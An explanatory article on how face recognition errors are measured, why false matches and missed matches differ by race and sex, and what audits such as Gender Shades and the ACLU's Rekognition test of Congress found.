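# Racial and Gender Disparities in Facial Recognition Errors and Their Effect on Trust

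## How face recognition works and how its errors are counted

Face recognition is software that compares images of faces to confirm or discover who someone is. Research on it began in the mid-1960s, when Woodrow Bledsoe and colleagues had people mark the landmarks of each face by hand before a computer compared them. Since 2014 most developers have switched to neural networks, programs that learn from large collections of example photographs. The technology now unlocks phones, checks passports at border gates and gives police names to follow up. It makes mistakes in all of these uses, and many systems have error rates that vary with the race and sex of the person pictured. These differences raise the question of whether Black, Latino and white people trust the technology to different degrees and, if so, whether that is because they know about the error rates. A group could instead trust the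 technology less for other reasons, such as that group's history with the police.

Face recognition software makes two kinds of error, which usually affect different people. At a passport gate, it may fail to match a traveller to her own passport photo, so the gate stays shut and she has to try again or go to an officer. In a police search, it may match a stranger to a picture from a crime scene, so a man who was never there becomes a suspect. Patrick Grother, a computer scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that runs the largest public tests of face recognition, said in a NIST announcement that the first error is often merely an inconvenience, while the second can put the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny. A single "accuracy" figure does not show which error a system tends to make.

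### From photograph to score

*Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a review by the US National Academies, divides a recognition algorithm into three parts. A detector finds the face in the image, then usually rotates, crops and shrinks it, often to 112 by 112 pixels, which is too coarse to show skin pores. A feature extractor, now usually a neural network, converts that small picture into a list of numbers called a template. A comparator calculates how close two templates are, for example by measuring the angle between them. It outputs a similarity score, and by convention a higher score means more similar faces.

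Developers train the network on photographs labeled by identity, covering tens of thousands to tens of millions of people. Training continues until pictures of the same person give similar templates despite changes in lighting, pose and age, and pictures of different people give different ones. The finished network holds no record of any particular individual, so it can process faces that were not in its training set. In practice, these are nearly all the faces it processes.

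Each developer chooses its own scale for similarity scores, such as 0 to 1, 0 to 100, or even 0 to 19,000, and a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90 percent chance that the faces belong to the same person. A low score does not prove that two photos show different people, since a badly blurred picture will score low against almost anything. To turn scores into decisions, the operator sets a threshold, often on the supplier's advice, and counts any score at or above it as a match.

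Accuracy depends heavily on image quality. The National Academies report that leading algorithms from 2023 found the right person in 99.9 percent of searches against 12 million mugshots, with photographs taken under mostly ideal conditions. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, accuracy is much lower and harder to measure with surveillance images of people who are not cooperating. Some attempts produce no score because the camera captures no usable picture or the detector finds no face, and testers count these failures separately.

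### Comparing two photos, searching many

In verification (one-to-one, or 1:1, matching), the software compares two photos to decide whether they show the same person. Phones and many passport gates work this way. In identification (one-to-many, or 1:N, matching), it searches a database of many people, the gallery, for matches to one photo, the probe. Most search algorithms compare the probe's template with every template in the gallery and sort the results by score, although a sizable minority take shortcuts or adjust the scores.

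The system's settings determine what happens next. In a test report for the police, the UK's National Physical Laboratory names two (NPL, 2025): how many top matches to return, and the similarity threshold a face must meet to make the list. An automatic system relies mainly on the threshold. For example, a boarding gate that searches a gallery of booked passengers opens when someone scores above it, and nobody reviews the result unless something goes wrong.

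Criminal investigations have traditionally used face recognition without a threshold. The software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, say fifty, in ranked order, and a person decides whether any of them is right. It returns fifty faces even when the person in the probe is not in the gallery, in which case all fifty are wrong. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) conclude in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* that group differences in the algorithm's own false positive rate are immaterial here, because that rate is 100 percent for everybody. The human reviewer's ability to reject the wrong candidates matters instead.

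British police distinguish retrospective face recognition, which searches a stored image after an event, from live face recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist in real time. The Home Office says that trained operators, never the algorithm, will make the decisions in the new national retrospective service. A live system has to use a threshold because officers could not review fifty candidates for every passer-by.

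### The four error rates

Each task has its own pair of error rates.

| Rate | What testers run | What counts as an error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| False match rate (FMR) | Comparisons of two different people | A score at or above the threshold | 3 wrong matches in 100,000 comparisons, or 0.003% |
| False non-match rate (FNMR) | Comparisons of two photos of one person | A score below the threshold | 5 missed matches in 1,000 comparisons, or 0.5% |
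| False positive identification rate (FPIR) | Searches for people who are not in the gallery | Anyone at all comes back at or above the threshold | 2 false alarms in 1,000 searches, or 0.2% |
| False negative identification rate (FNIR) | Searches for people who are in the gallery | The right person does not come back at or above the threshold | 10 misses in 1,000 searches, or 1% |

The first example is the setting NIST uses for the false match figures in *FRTE Demographics*, a running table of results. NIST fixes each algorithm's threshold so that 3 in 100,000 comparisons of different people give a match overall. The false alarm example is the rate set for women born in Eastern Europe in NIST's search tests. The other two examples are only illustrations. For a ranked list without a threshold, FNIR is the share of searches in which the right person is missing from the list.

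A false match rate also depends on which strangers the testers pair up. Random pairs include many people who are easy to tell apart, such as an old man and a young woman. NIST therefore pairs people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Grother and colleagues cite a US government study in which pairing people by age, sex and race gave false match rates about a hundred times as high as random pairing did.

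Rates this small can look too small to worry about. At a passport gate they may be, but a search repeats the comparison for every face in the gallery. If the comparisons are independent and each has the same false match rate, then for a gallery of N people

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, which is roughly N × FMR while that product stays small.

With an FMR of 3 in 100,000 and a gallery of 10,000 people, the formula gives about 0.26. About one in four searches for someone not in the gallery would produce a false alarm, so search systems need much stricter thresholds.

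The same arithmetic magnifies differences between groups. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) works through an imaginary gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. Suppose that two different women match wrongly once in 100,000 comparisons, two different men once in 10 million, and a woman and a man never. The approximate formula gives a false alarm rate of 0.2 for women and 0.008 for men. If an operator then searches for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not in the gallery, about 200 of the women and 8 of the men will match somebody, even though women make up only a fifth of the gallery. The number of people harmed thus depends on the algorithm, on who is in the gallery and on whom the operator chooses to search for. (The formula fails for algorithms that do not run N separate comparisons, and those need tests of their own.)

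### What moving the threshold does

Suppose five pairs of photos of the same person score 0.62, 0.71, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.93, and five pairs of different people score 0.20, 0.31, 0.45, 0.58 and 0.66. With a threshold of 0.60, the system accepts all five true matches but also the pair of different people that scored 0.66. Raising the threshold to 0.70 removes that false match but also rejects the true match at 0.62. No threshold gets all ten right, because the two sets of scores overlap. Moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other, but a better algorithm or camera can shrink the overlap.

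Where to set the match threshold depends on the harm each error does and on who is being scanned. One of NIST's examples is a pharmacy that uses verification before dispensing a prescription drug. Nearly every customer is who they claim to be, so the common error is a missed match, which causes a short delay, while the rare false match lets an impostor through. At a stadium with a watchlist, tens of thousands of people pass the cameras in a day and almost none of them are on the list, so the false matches fall on bystanders. A missed match may even help the person who goes unrecognized, such as someone who was refused a visa and applies again under another name.

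Most systems apply one threshold to everybody, so groups whose scores differ can have different error rates. If photos of different women tend to score higher than photos of different men, the same threshold produces more false matches among women. A group whose scores are also higher when two photos show the same person may have fewer missed matches. Grother and colleagues criticise academic studies that compare groups' missed matches at the same false match rate instead of the same threshold. That method hides the differences in false matches that would occur in real use.

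Researchers call such a gap a demographic differential and can express it as a difference or a ratio. ISO/IEC's *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (2024), the international standard, gives the example of two groups with false match rates of 1 percent and 3 percent, a gap of 2 percentage points or a factor of 3. A ratio can sound alarming even when both rates are tiny, and a difference that sounds trivial can produce many extra false matches when a search covers a million faces, so readers also need the underlying rates. For more than two groups, the standard divides the worst group's rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates, or uses the Gini coefficient, an inequality index from economics that runs from 0 (all groups equal) to 1.

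### How studies decide who belongs to which group

Every one of these comparisons needs a label for each person, and the labels come from sources that were mostly built for something else.

Many of the race and sex labels in American test data come from police records. NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019) describes a set of mugshots of about 12.3 million people, each with a one-letter race code from an FBI data standard. The code for Asian covers Chinese, Indian and Samoan people. There is no code for Latino people. The code for white includes people of "Mexican, Puerto Rican, Cuban, Central or South American" origin, "regardless of race", so read literally, the standard classes a Black Puerto Rican man as white. If error rates for Latino people differ from those for other people coded as white, the error rate for "white" combines the two, and nobody can separate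 them afterwards. NIST also could not establish whether people stated their own sex or an officer filled it in.

Travel and immigration photos are usually labeled with the person's country of birth but not their race. NIST uses the country as a stand-in for ethnicity, and only for countries with little recent long-distance migration, which excludes the United States, Britain and France. Results for people born in West Africa are therefore only a rough guide to results for Black Americans. The 2019 tests included people born in Central America, but the newer search tests compare four regions (Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia and South Asia), none in Latin America.

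Volunteers in a laboratory can state their own race. Their answers capture how they see themselves, which is what a survey of trust needs, but only roughly indicate what the camera records, because people who choose the same category can have very different skin tones. Some researchers therefore measure skin tone directly. The traditional tool is the Fitzpatrick scale, a set of six skin types that dermatologists devised to describe how skin reacts to sunlight. Participants can pick their own type from written descriptions, or raters can judge it from a photograph, though judging from photographs is error-prone. *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* (2021) warns that misclassification is likely to be worst for photographs taken in uncontrolled settings.

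Software that calculates skin lightness from photos is also unreliable. *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (2021) compared such values with readings from a colorimeter, an instrument that records skin colour by contact with the face. The colorimeter readings formed separate peaks for Black and white volunteers, but the values from photos overlapped heavily, and those for a single person often varied by more than the gap between the two groups. Even a perfect measurement of skin tone would not capture ethnicity, since Latino people can have any skin tone.

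These mismatches matter when researchers compare error rates with opinion surveys. A survey may report what people who call themselves Latino think of face recognition, while the main error tables have no row for them. This makes it harder to say what "known" disparity might have shaped the views of Latino respondents than those of Black respondents.

### Face recognition and gender classification

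Some of the most widely cited figures on bias come from tests of gender classification, not face recognition. Gender classification software predicts a person's sex from a single photo using built-in categories, while face recognition has no such categories and works only by comparing templates. *Gender Shades*, the 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru that brought the subject to wide attention, tested classification. Both the National Academies and Grother and colleagues object to the common habit of quoting its results as error rates for face recognition. Software that often misclassifies women as men may or may not confuse one woman with another, and finding out requires a separate test.

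Official usage has added to the confusion. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) finds no universally accepted definition of the term, and cites a federal audit report that used it for detecting and analysing faces as well as recognising them. NIST ran its tests of recognition and analysis under one name until 2023, when it split them into one programme for recognition and another for face analysis, which includes estimating a person's age.

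### Three things people mean by trust

"Trust in face recognition" can mean confidence that the software usually names the right person. It can also mean confidence that the operator, such as a police force, airline or shop, will use the software fairly and check its results. Acceptance of a particular use is different from both, and a survey question about whether police should scan crowds measures acceptance.

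People's answers about the software's accuracy, its use and the police need not be correlated. Someone who thinks the software is nearly perfect may oppose it because a system that never misses a face is a powerful surveillance tool. Someone else may doubt its accuracy but happily use it to unlock a phone, where a failure only means trying again. A third person may have no opinion about the software but firmly trust or distrust the local police.

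News of unequal error rates bears most directly on confidence in the technology's accuracy. It could also lower confidence in the operator if people take the errors as a sign of carelessness or indifference, but people who already distrusted the police may have little confidence left to lose. A survey can show that groups differ on any of the three. To show that knowing about the error rates causes the difference, researchers have to tell some people about the disparities, withhold that information from a comparable group, and compare their answers.

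## Why one system makes more errors for some groups

False matches and missed matches have mostly different causes. A group has more false matches when the algorithm gives higher similarity scores to pairs of different people within that group, which happens even with excellent photographs. Missed matches usually come from poor photographs, and some cameras and lighting produce worse photographs of some people than of others. Better cameras therefore reduce missed matches but do little to reduce false matches, which can make the wrong person a suspect.

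### One threshold, two sets of scores

Suppose an algorithm's scores for pairs of strangers follow a bell curve in each of two groups, with the same spread. The operator picks a threshold that 1 in 10,000 pairs in group A exceed. If group B's curve lies half a standard deviation higher, about 6 in 10,000 of its pairs exceed the same threshold. Group B's false match rate is therefore about six times as high, even though the two curves overlap by about 80 percent and most pairs of strangers in B score much like pairs in A.

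A stricter threshold lowers both rates but can widen the ratio between them. If only 1 in a million pairs in A exceed the threshold, about 10 in a million pairs in B do. These numbers are only an illustration, because real scores don't always follow a bell curve, but NIST attributes gaps in false matches to shifted score distributions like these. The far end of the curve matters most. Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* that systems operate there, and that training on balanced groups can improve the average scores without fixing the far end.

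### Missed matches and the camera

According to NIST, missed matches can result from under-exposing dark skin, over-exposing fair skin, or photographing a very tall or very short person at an angle because nobody adjusted the camera. The racial gap can reverse with the type of photo. In NIST's 2019 tests, white people had more missed matches than Black people in mugshots but fewer in lower-quality images.

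*Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* cites an experiment in which Black volunteers had more missed matches than white volunteers. Poor capture of skin that reflects less light explained the difference better than race did, and the effect varied from camera to camera. If the algorithm alone caused the gap, it should have appeared with every camera.

A facial recognition system must first detect a face, and this step can also fail more often for some groups. Researchers from the Maryland Test Facility and the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) examined three open-source face detectors. According to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition systems based on older methods show high levels of bias*, detection failed in 0.28 percent of cases for people with the lightest skin and 24.34 percent for those with the darkest. Skin tone predicted these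 failures better than self-reported race. The researchers blamed outdated methods that are still widely used, and the gap disappeared when they tried a more carefully curated set of photographs. A developer who tested only on curated photographs would have missed the problem. However, these figures are for old detectors and do not measure how often a modern commercial system confuses two people.

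### How a search magnifies the gap

In the search formula, FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, the term (1 − FMR)^N is the chance that all N comparisons correctly find no match. Strangers of different sex or ethnicity rarely match, so N should count only the gallery members who belong to the searched person's own group. Suppose there are 100,000 of them. An FMR of one in a million gives a false alarm in 9.5 percent of searches, and an FMR of one in 100,000 gives one in 63 percent. (The ratio between the groups has fallen from 10 to just under 7, because no rate can exceed 100 percent. In a gigantic gallery nearly every search would produce a false alarm, whoever the person was.)

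Counting only one's own group is an approximation. Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021), in *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification*, give the fuller version for a gallery with two groups, x and y:

FPIR for x = 1 − (1 − FMR within x)^(number of x) × (1 − FMR between x and y)^(number of y).

They tested it with ArcFace, an open-source algorithm, on about 13,000 people from MORPH, a research collection of mugshot-style photographs. In one-to-one comparisons, ArcFace wrongly matched women with other women almost four times as often as it wrongly matched men with other men. False matches between a woman and a man were about one-tenth as common as false matches between two people of the same sex. The team then searched galleries with different proportions of women and men.

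With equal numbers of women and men in the gallery, women still had a higher false alarm rate than men. The gap was much wider when women made up 75 or 90 percent of the gallery. With 75 percent men, the two rates were nearly the same, and with 90 percent men, men had the higher rate. The formula somewhat overestimated the rates but predicted the ratio between them very closely.

An algorithm with equal false match rates can still produce more false matches for one group in a search if the gallery consists mostly of that group. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2020) notes that African American men can make up the majority of a police gallery in the United States. A Black man who is not in such a gallery is compared with far more people who resemble him than a white woman is.

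Some search algorithms don't follow the formula. Some developers adjust each score based on the other scores in the same search. Others arrange the templates in an index or graph, so the software can find likely matches without comparing the probe with every template. According to NIST, the false alarm rate of some of these algorithms stays roughly constant as the gallery grows.

Group differences can also change between the two tasks. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) suggests that, other factors being equal, African American men should have the lowest false alarm rate in searches with photos of government-ID quality. According to the paper, the outcome in practice depends on how often the operator searches for people from each group who are not in the gallery.

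### When most alerts are wrong

Most alerts can be false even when the false alarm rate is low, because few of the people who walk past a camera are on the watchlist. For example, 10,000 people from each of two groups might pass a live system, with only 5 in each group on the watchlist.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted people among 10,000 passers-by | 5 | 5 |
| Correct alerts, at a 90% hit rate | 4.5 | 4.5 |
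| False positive identification rate | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| False alerts | about 1 | about 10 |
| Share of alerts that are false | 18% | 69% |

The system finds wanted people equally well in both groups, but its alerts usually identify the right person in group A and the wrong person in group B. If only one person in each group were wanted, the share of false alerts would rise to 53 percent in group A and 92 percent in group B.

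People are likely to form very different impressions of the same system depending on which error rate they hear. The police could truthfully say that it wrongly flags one in 1,000 innocent passers-by in group B, while a critic could say, just as truthfully, that about seven in ten of its alerts for that group are wrong.

### What experiments have found about the causes

**Resemblance within groups.** Howard and colleagues ran five commercial algorithms on photos of 333 volunteers from a DHS test. All five gave higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers of the same race and sex than to pairs who differed in both. An iris recognition algorithm, used as a control, showed no such effect. The team used principal component analysis, which separates the variation in scores into independent patterns, and attributed about 10 percent of the variation to race and sex (6 to 14 percent, depending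 on the algorithm), compared with less than 2 percent for irises.

This finding explains why false matches mostly occur within a group and why the make-up of the gallery matters so much, but it does not explain why systems wrongly match two Black women more often than two white men, since the people in each pair share the same race and sex.

The most popular explanation is that developers train their algorithms on too few faces from some groups. *Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that East Asia and India together supplied only 8 percent of the data in common training sets. The Federation of American Scientists also points to an older finding that Western algorithms did better on white faces than on East Asian ones, while East Asian algorithms did better on East Asian faces than on white ones.

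Experiments that change only the training data give a more complicated picture. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) reviews work in which Vítor Albiero and colleagues trained a network five times, using training sets of equal size but different proportions of women and men. The table shows the percentage of true matches that the system accepted for white people in MORPH at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000.

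| Training images | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| All women | 90.91 | 97.71 |
| 75% women | 98.59 | 97.57 |
| Half and half | 99.24 | 97.45 |
| 75% men | 99.21 | 96.51 |
| All men | 99.50 | 94.94 |

Facial recognition clearly does worse on a group left out of the training data. But when a network was trained on equal numbers of women and men, women still scored about 1.8 points lower, and the gap was smallest when the training data had three times as many women as men. Even a network trained only on women did worse on women than the equally trained network did on men. The table covers only true matches that were accepted, so it doesn't show whether balanced training data would close the gap in false matches.

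The results for race are similar. *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021) varied the mix of four racial groups in the training data and found that equal shares gave neither the highest accuracy nor the most even results. The most even results came from various mixes that included African faces. In *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias* (2022), models trained on one race had the widest spread of error rates on average, and models trained on all the races had the narrowest. However, a much larger unbalanced training set gave results about as even as a smaller balanced one did, with lower error rates for every race.

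A training set with equal numbers of photos from each group may still be unbalanced. The Federation of American Scientists describes a well-known training set with equal shares of four races in which the Asian and Indian faces consistently appeared larger in the frame. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) argues that some images from a group teach the network more than others. It replaced fixed racial categories with continuous labels, and balancing the data by these labels lowered two measures of bias.

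**Skin tone.** *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* reviews work by K. S. Krishnapriya and colleagues that found little evidence of darker skin causing false matches. News reports have often said that face recognition gets worse as skin gets darker. The researchers looked only at African American men. They compared pairs of strangers who scored just above the threshold for a 1-in-10,000 false match rate with pairs from the middle of the score range. If dark skin caused false matches, it should have been more common in the high-scoring pairs. Three people rated the skin tone of each face on a six-point scale, and the ratings were almost the same in both samples, with two different algorithms. A repeat with colour-corrected photos, six raters and automatic measurements gave the same result.

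The photos included almost no men with the two lightest ratings, so the experiment shows little about very light skin. It also doesn't rule out that similar skin tones lead the software to score strangers as more alike. *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* cites a finding that pairs with the same skin tone were more common among pairs of strangers with high similarity scores, even though darker skin did not appear to be the driving factor. Skin tone therefore looks like a weak explanation for false matches, though it is a good one for problems with under-exposed photos and old face detectors.

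In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan (2020) tested software that analyses faces instead of recognising them, using ordinary photo collections and artificial faces that varied one feature at a time. Tests on the photo collections suggested biases by gender and skin colour, while tests on the artificial faces suggested biases by gender, hair length, age and facial hair.

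**Differences in the photographs.** Photos of different groups might differ in pose, age or lighting, which could create a gap in error rates unrelated to the faces themselves. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, removed this possibility by using a face generator. They made six versions of each of 100 starting faces (Black, white and East Asian, male and female) and varied pose, lighting, age and expression in the same way across all versions. Generated faces have no real identity to check against, so nine people judged whether each of 48,000 pairs showed the same person.

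On generated faces, three open research algorithms made the fewest errors for white faces and more for Black and East Asian ones. Human judges found no such difference between groups in how alike the paired faces looked, which suggests that the gap came from the algorithms. But the generator changed every feature associated with race at once, so the experiment cannot show which feature matters. Generated faces may also have flaws. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) found that groups ranked similarly by false match rate on a different synthetic set and on real faces, with a correlation of 0.75, but the uncertainty was wide (0.36 to 0.93).

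**Hair and makeup.** The causes of the gender gap are better understood. In *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy*, Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used software to mark which parts of each photo were face. Women's photos showed less face, mainly because their hair more often covered the ears and the sides of the face. The researchers cropped all the images to the same area and paired each woman's photo with a man's showing nearly the same parts. This left 4,730 photos of each sex for white people and 12,383 for African Americans. In both groups, women's missed matches fell to the men's level or slightly below. In a third set, of Asian celebrities, the gap shrank but did not close. Balancing the photos for makeup further improved the results for women.

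Women's false match rate stayed higher, however. Albiero and colleagues concluded from a clustering analysis that two women's faces are inherently more similar than two men's. In *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) later offered a less biological explanation, that beards and moustaches make men look more different from one another. When they balanced the test photos for how hair covered the face, most of the overall gender gap disappeared, both for white people and for African Americans, and with two algorithms. Face shape seems to contribute little. Matching men and women on the ratio of face width to height, or on how much face height varied within each sex, did not change the gender difference in similarity scores for photos of different people.

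Good evidence supports poor image capture and hairstyles as explanations for missed matches. The evidence only partly supports training data as an explanation, since leaving a group out increases errors for that group, but including equal numbers from each group does not guarantee equal error rates. The cause of the racial gap in false matches is not settled. Commercial developers rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot check how much it contributes to the gap in the products that police and border agencies buy.

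### Putting the gap into one number

A table of error rates for many groups is hard to compare between algorithms, so testers condense it. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* gives suitable figures for one system on FairFace, a collection of real faces. The figures include Latino people, unlike NIST's newer search tests. The false match rates below are scaled so that the median group is 1.

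| Group | Relative false match rate |
|---|---|
| Indian | 2.5 |
| Southeast Asian | 2.1 |
| East Asian | 1.2 |
| Black | 1.0 |
| Middle Eastern | 1.0 |
| Latino | 0.7 |
| White | 0.3 |

The geometric mean is the seventh root of the product of the seven rates (1.32), which is 1.04. The worst rate divided by this is 2.5 / 1.04, or 2.4. The Gini coefficient, in the version that runs from 0 to 1 for any number of groups, is the average difference across all pairs of groups (0.91) divided by twice the ordinary mean (2 × 1.26), or 0.36. The ratio of worst to best is much larger, at 8.7 before rounding, because it depends entirely on two groups. It is also unstable, and rose to 15.7 when the researchers changed the rule for removing duplicate photos.

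None of these numbers identifies the group with the highest error rate or gives the underlying rates. In the table, this system wrongly matched Latino faces more than twice as often as white faces but less often than Black faces. Other algorithms may rank the groups differently.

### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold. NIST advises operators to set it so that the false alarm rate is acceptable for the worst-affected group. In the search example above, a tenfold cut in false matches would lower that group's false alarm rate from 63 to 9.5 percent. But a stricter threshold also causes more missed matches for everyone, including groups that already had few false alarms. A British dispute over the threshold for police searches is about this trade-off. The ratio of false alarms between groups can also stay the same or grow, even as fewer people are harmed.

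Giving each group its own threshold would equalise false matches directly, and Drozdowski and colleagues suggest exploring thresholds that depend on who is in the photos. NIST observes that a system usually cannot adjust itself to the person in the probe. It would first have to guess that person's race and sex, which adds another source of error, and the right group is unclear for someone of mixed ancestry. Equalising false match rates might also make missed matches unequal. If group B needs a higher threshold than group A because photos of different people score higher in B, but photos of the same person do not, the system will more often fail to match B's members to their own photos.

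Drozdowski and colleagues also raise the idea of balancing the gallery, for example by adding synthetic faces. Their formula implies that extra faces can increase the number of false alarms but not reduce it. Balancing would therefore make the groups more equal by raising the false alarm rate of the group with the lower rate, unless the operator also tightened the threshold.

Developers could instead make the algorithm ignore features linked to race and sex. Howard and colleagues simulated this by removing the patterns in the scores that grouped people by those features. Scores for strangers of the same race and sex then moved closer to those for other strangers. The gap between scores for true matches and strangers also narrowed, which lowered accuracy, though they judged the loss modest. Linghu and colleagues try to fix the tail during training by controlling which faces the network compares.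 They report fairer results than with balanced data alone, and competitive accuracy.

The Federation of American Scientists followed successive versions of several companies' algorithms through NIST's tests. Some companies substantially reduced both the absolute and the relative gap in error rates between groups within two or three years. Other companies' algorithms became more accurate overall, but the ratio of error rates between groups stayed the same or grew.

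## The first audits of commercial face-analysis products

Most of the error rates the public has heard come from a few small audits that outsiders ran on commercial products in 2017 and 2018. The auditors didn't need the companies' help, because anyone with an account could send photographs to the software and record its answers. They found large gaps between groups, and several companies soon improved their products. The best-known audit tested gender classification rather than face recognition.

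### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini told Congress in *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)* (2019) that, as a graduate student at MIT, she had found that some face software could not detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. The photo collections used for testing were unlikely to expose such problems. In one US government collection, 79.6 percent of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4 percent were darker-skinned women, so a product could fail badly on those women and still get a high overall score.

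For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and populations that were mostly dark-skinned or mostly light-skinned. Three people, including both authors, labeled each face by sex and by skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and a dermatologist decided the final skin type. Buolamwini and Gebru then grouped types I to III as "lighter" and types IV to VI as "darker", partly because a skin type judged from a photo can easily be off by one. The set includes no Latin American country, so the audit has no figure for Latino people.

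In April and May 2017, "Gender Shades" tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. Each product classified the person in a portrait as "male" or "female". The table shows the percentage of people in each group whom each product misclassified.

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
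|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

Darker-skinned women made up 21 percent of the test set but accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the errors, depending on the product. IBM's software labeled about 94 of roughly 271 darker-skinned women as men, an error rate of 34.7 percent. Skin type alone does not explain the pattern, since Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men.

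The European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones, which could have created a gap by itself. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were of good, consistent quality and included both lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else, so photo quality was not the whole explanation. They cautioned that darker skin might not be the direct cause, because it could be correlated with face shapes or styles of appearance that were rare in the training data. Balakrishnan's later experiment with artificial faces is consistent with that possibility, since it suggested biases by hair length.

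*Gender Shades* tested gender classifiers, which do not compare faces with each other, so it did not measure a false match rate. The "false positive rate" it lists for each group refers to wrong gender labels. Buolamwini and Gebru left verification and identification to future work.

### The ACLU's search of Congress

In July 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, tested how accurately Rekognition, the face software that Amazon was marketing to police, identified people. *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) reports that the ACLU built a gallery of 25,000 publicly available arrest photos and searched it for every member of the House and Senate, using Amazon's default settings. The test cost $12.33. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 of the 535 members to someone who had been arrested.

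Eleven of the 28 falsely matched members of Congress, or 39 percent, were people of color, according to Bannister, a trade journalist. People of color made up only about 20 percent of Congress. Six of the 28 belonged to the Congressional Black Caucus. The ACLU gave no separate count for Latino members.

If none of the members was in the gallery, the false positive identification rate was 5.2 percent overall, roughly 10 percent for members of color and 4 percent for the others. Gizmodo reported an error rate of 39 percent for non-white members, but that figure was their share of the false matches. The rate for members of color was about 2.6 times the rate for the others, though this ratio is uncertain because there were only 28 false matches (95 percent confidence interval roughly 1.2 to 5.4). Part of the gap may come from the racial make-up of the gallery, which the ACLU did not report.

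Amazon objected to the confidence setting. Rekognition gives each match a percentage score, and by default it returned those scoring 80 or more. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) quotes an Amazon spokesperson who considered 80 percent acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" but advised police to use at least 95 percent. Matt Wood, who managed AI at Amazon's cloud division, then raised the recommended minimum for police to 99 percent in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018). Amazon ran a similar search at that setting, with a gallery more than 30 times as large. The search misidentified no member of Congress, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon dismisses ACLU criticism of its facial recognition technology*.

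The ACLU replied that 80 percent was Amazon's default and that Amazon never asked customers what they were using the software for. Amazon's website also showed an 80 percent setting in an example of face-based user verification. Amazon's result suggests that a stricter threshold can remove this kind of false match, but neither search was designed to count the true matches that a stricter threshold would miss.

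At least one police customer, the Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon, did not follow Amazon's advice. It used Rekognition to search about 350,000 mugshots. Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* reports that the office's spokesperson told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." The office later added that it used the results only as leads and that officers made the decisions. Without a threshold, the office relied entirely on officers to reject false matches.

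### The follow-up audit

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) examined whether publicly naming companies had made them improve their products. The three companies had received the *Gender Shades* results in December 2017, about two months before publication. All three released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about 190. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini tested the new versions on the same portraits. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, a small company, which the first audit had not covered. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each product's best and worst group.

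| Product | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 |

Amazon's product misclassified 31.4 percent of darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men, much as IBM's had done a year earlier. The contrast between the newly tested companies and those tested before suggests that public pressure worked, but nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so it is unclear from the audit whether they were improving more slowly than the others. The companies could also have tuned their software to this set of faces, since the first paper contained enough information to rebuild the set.

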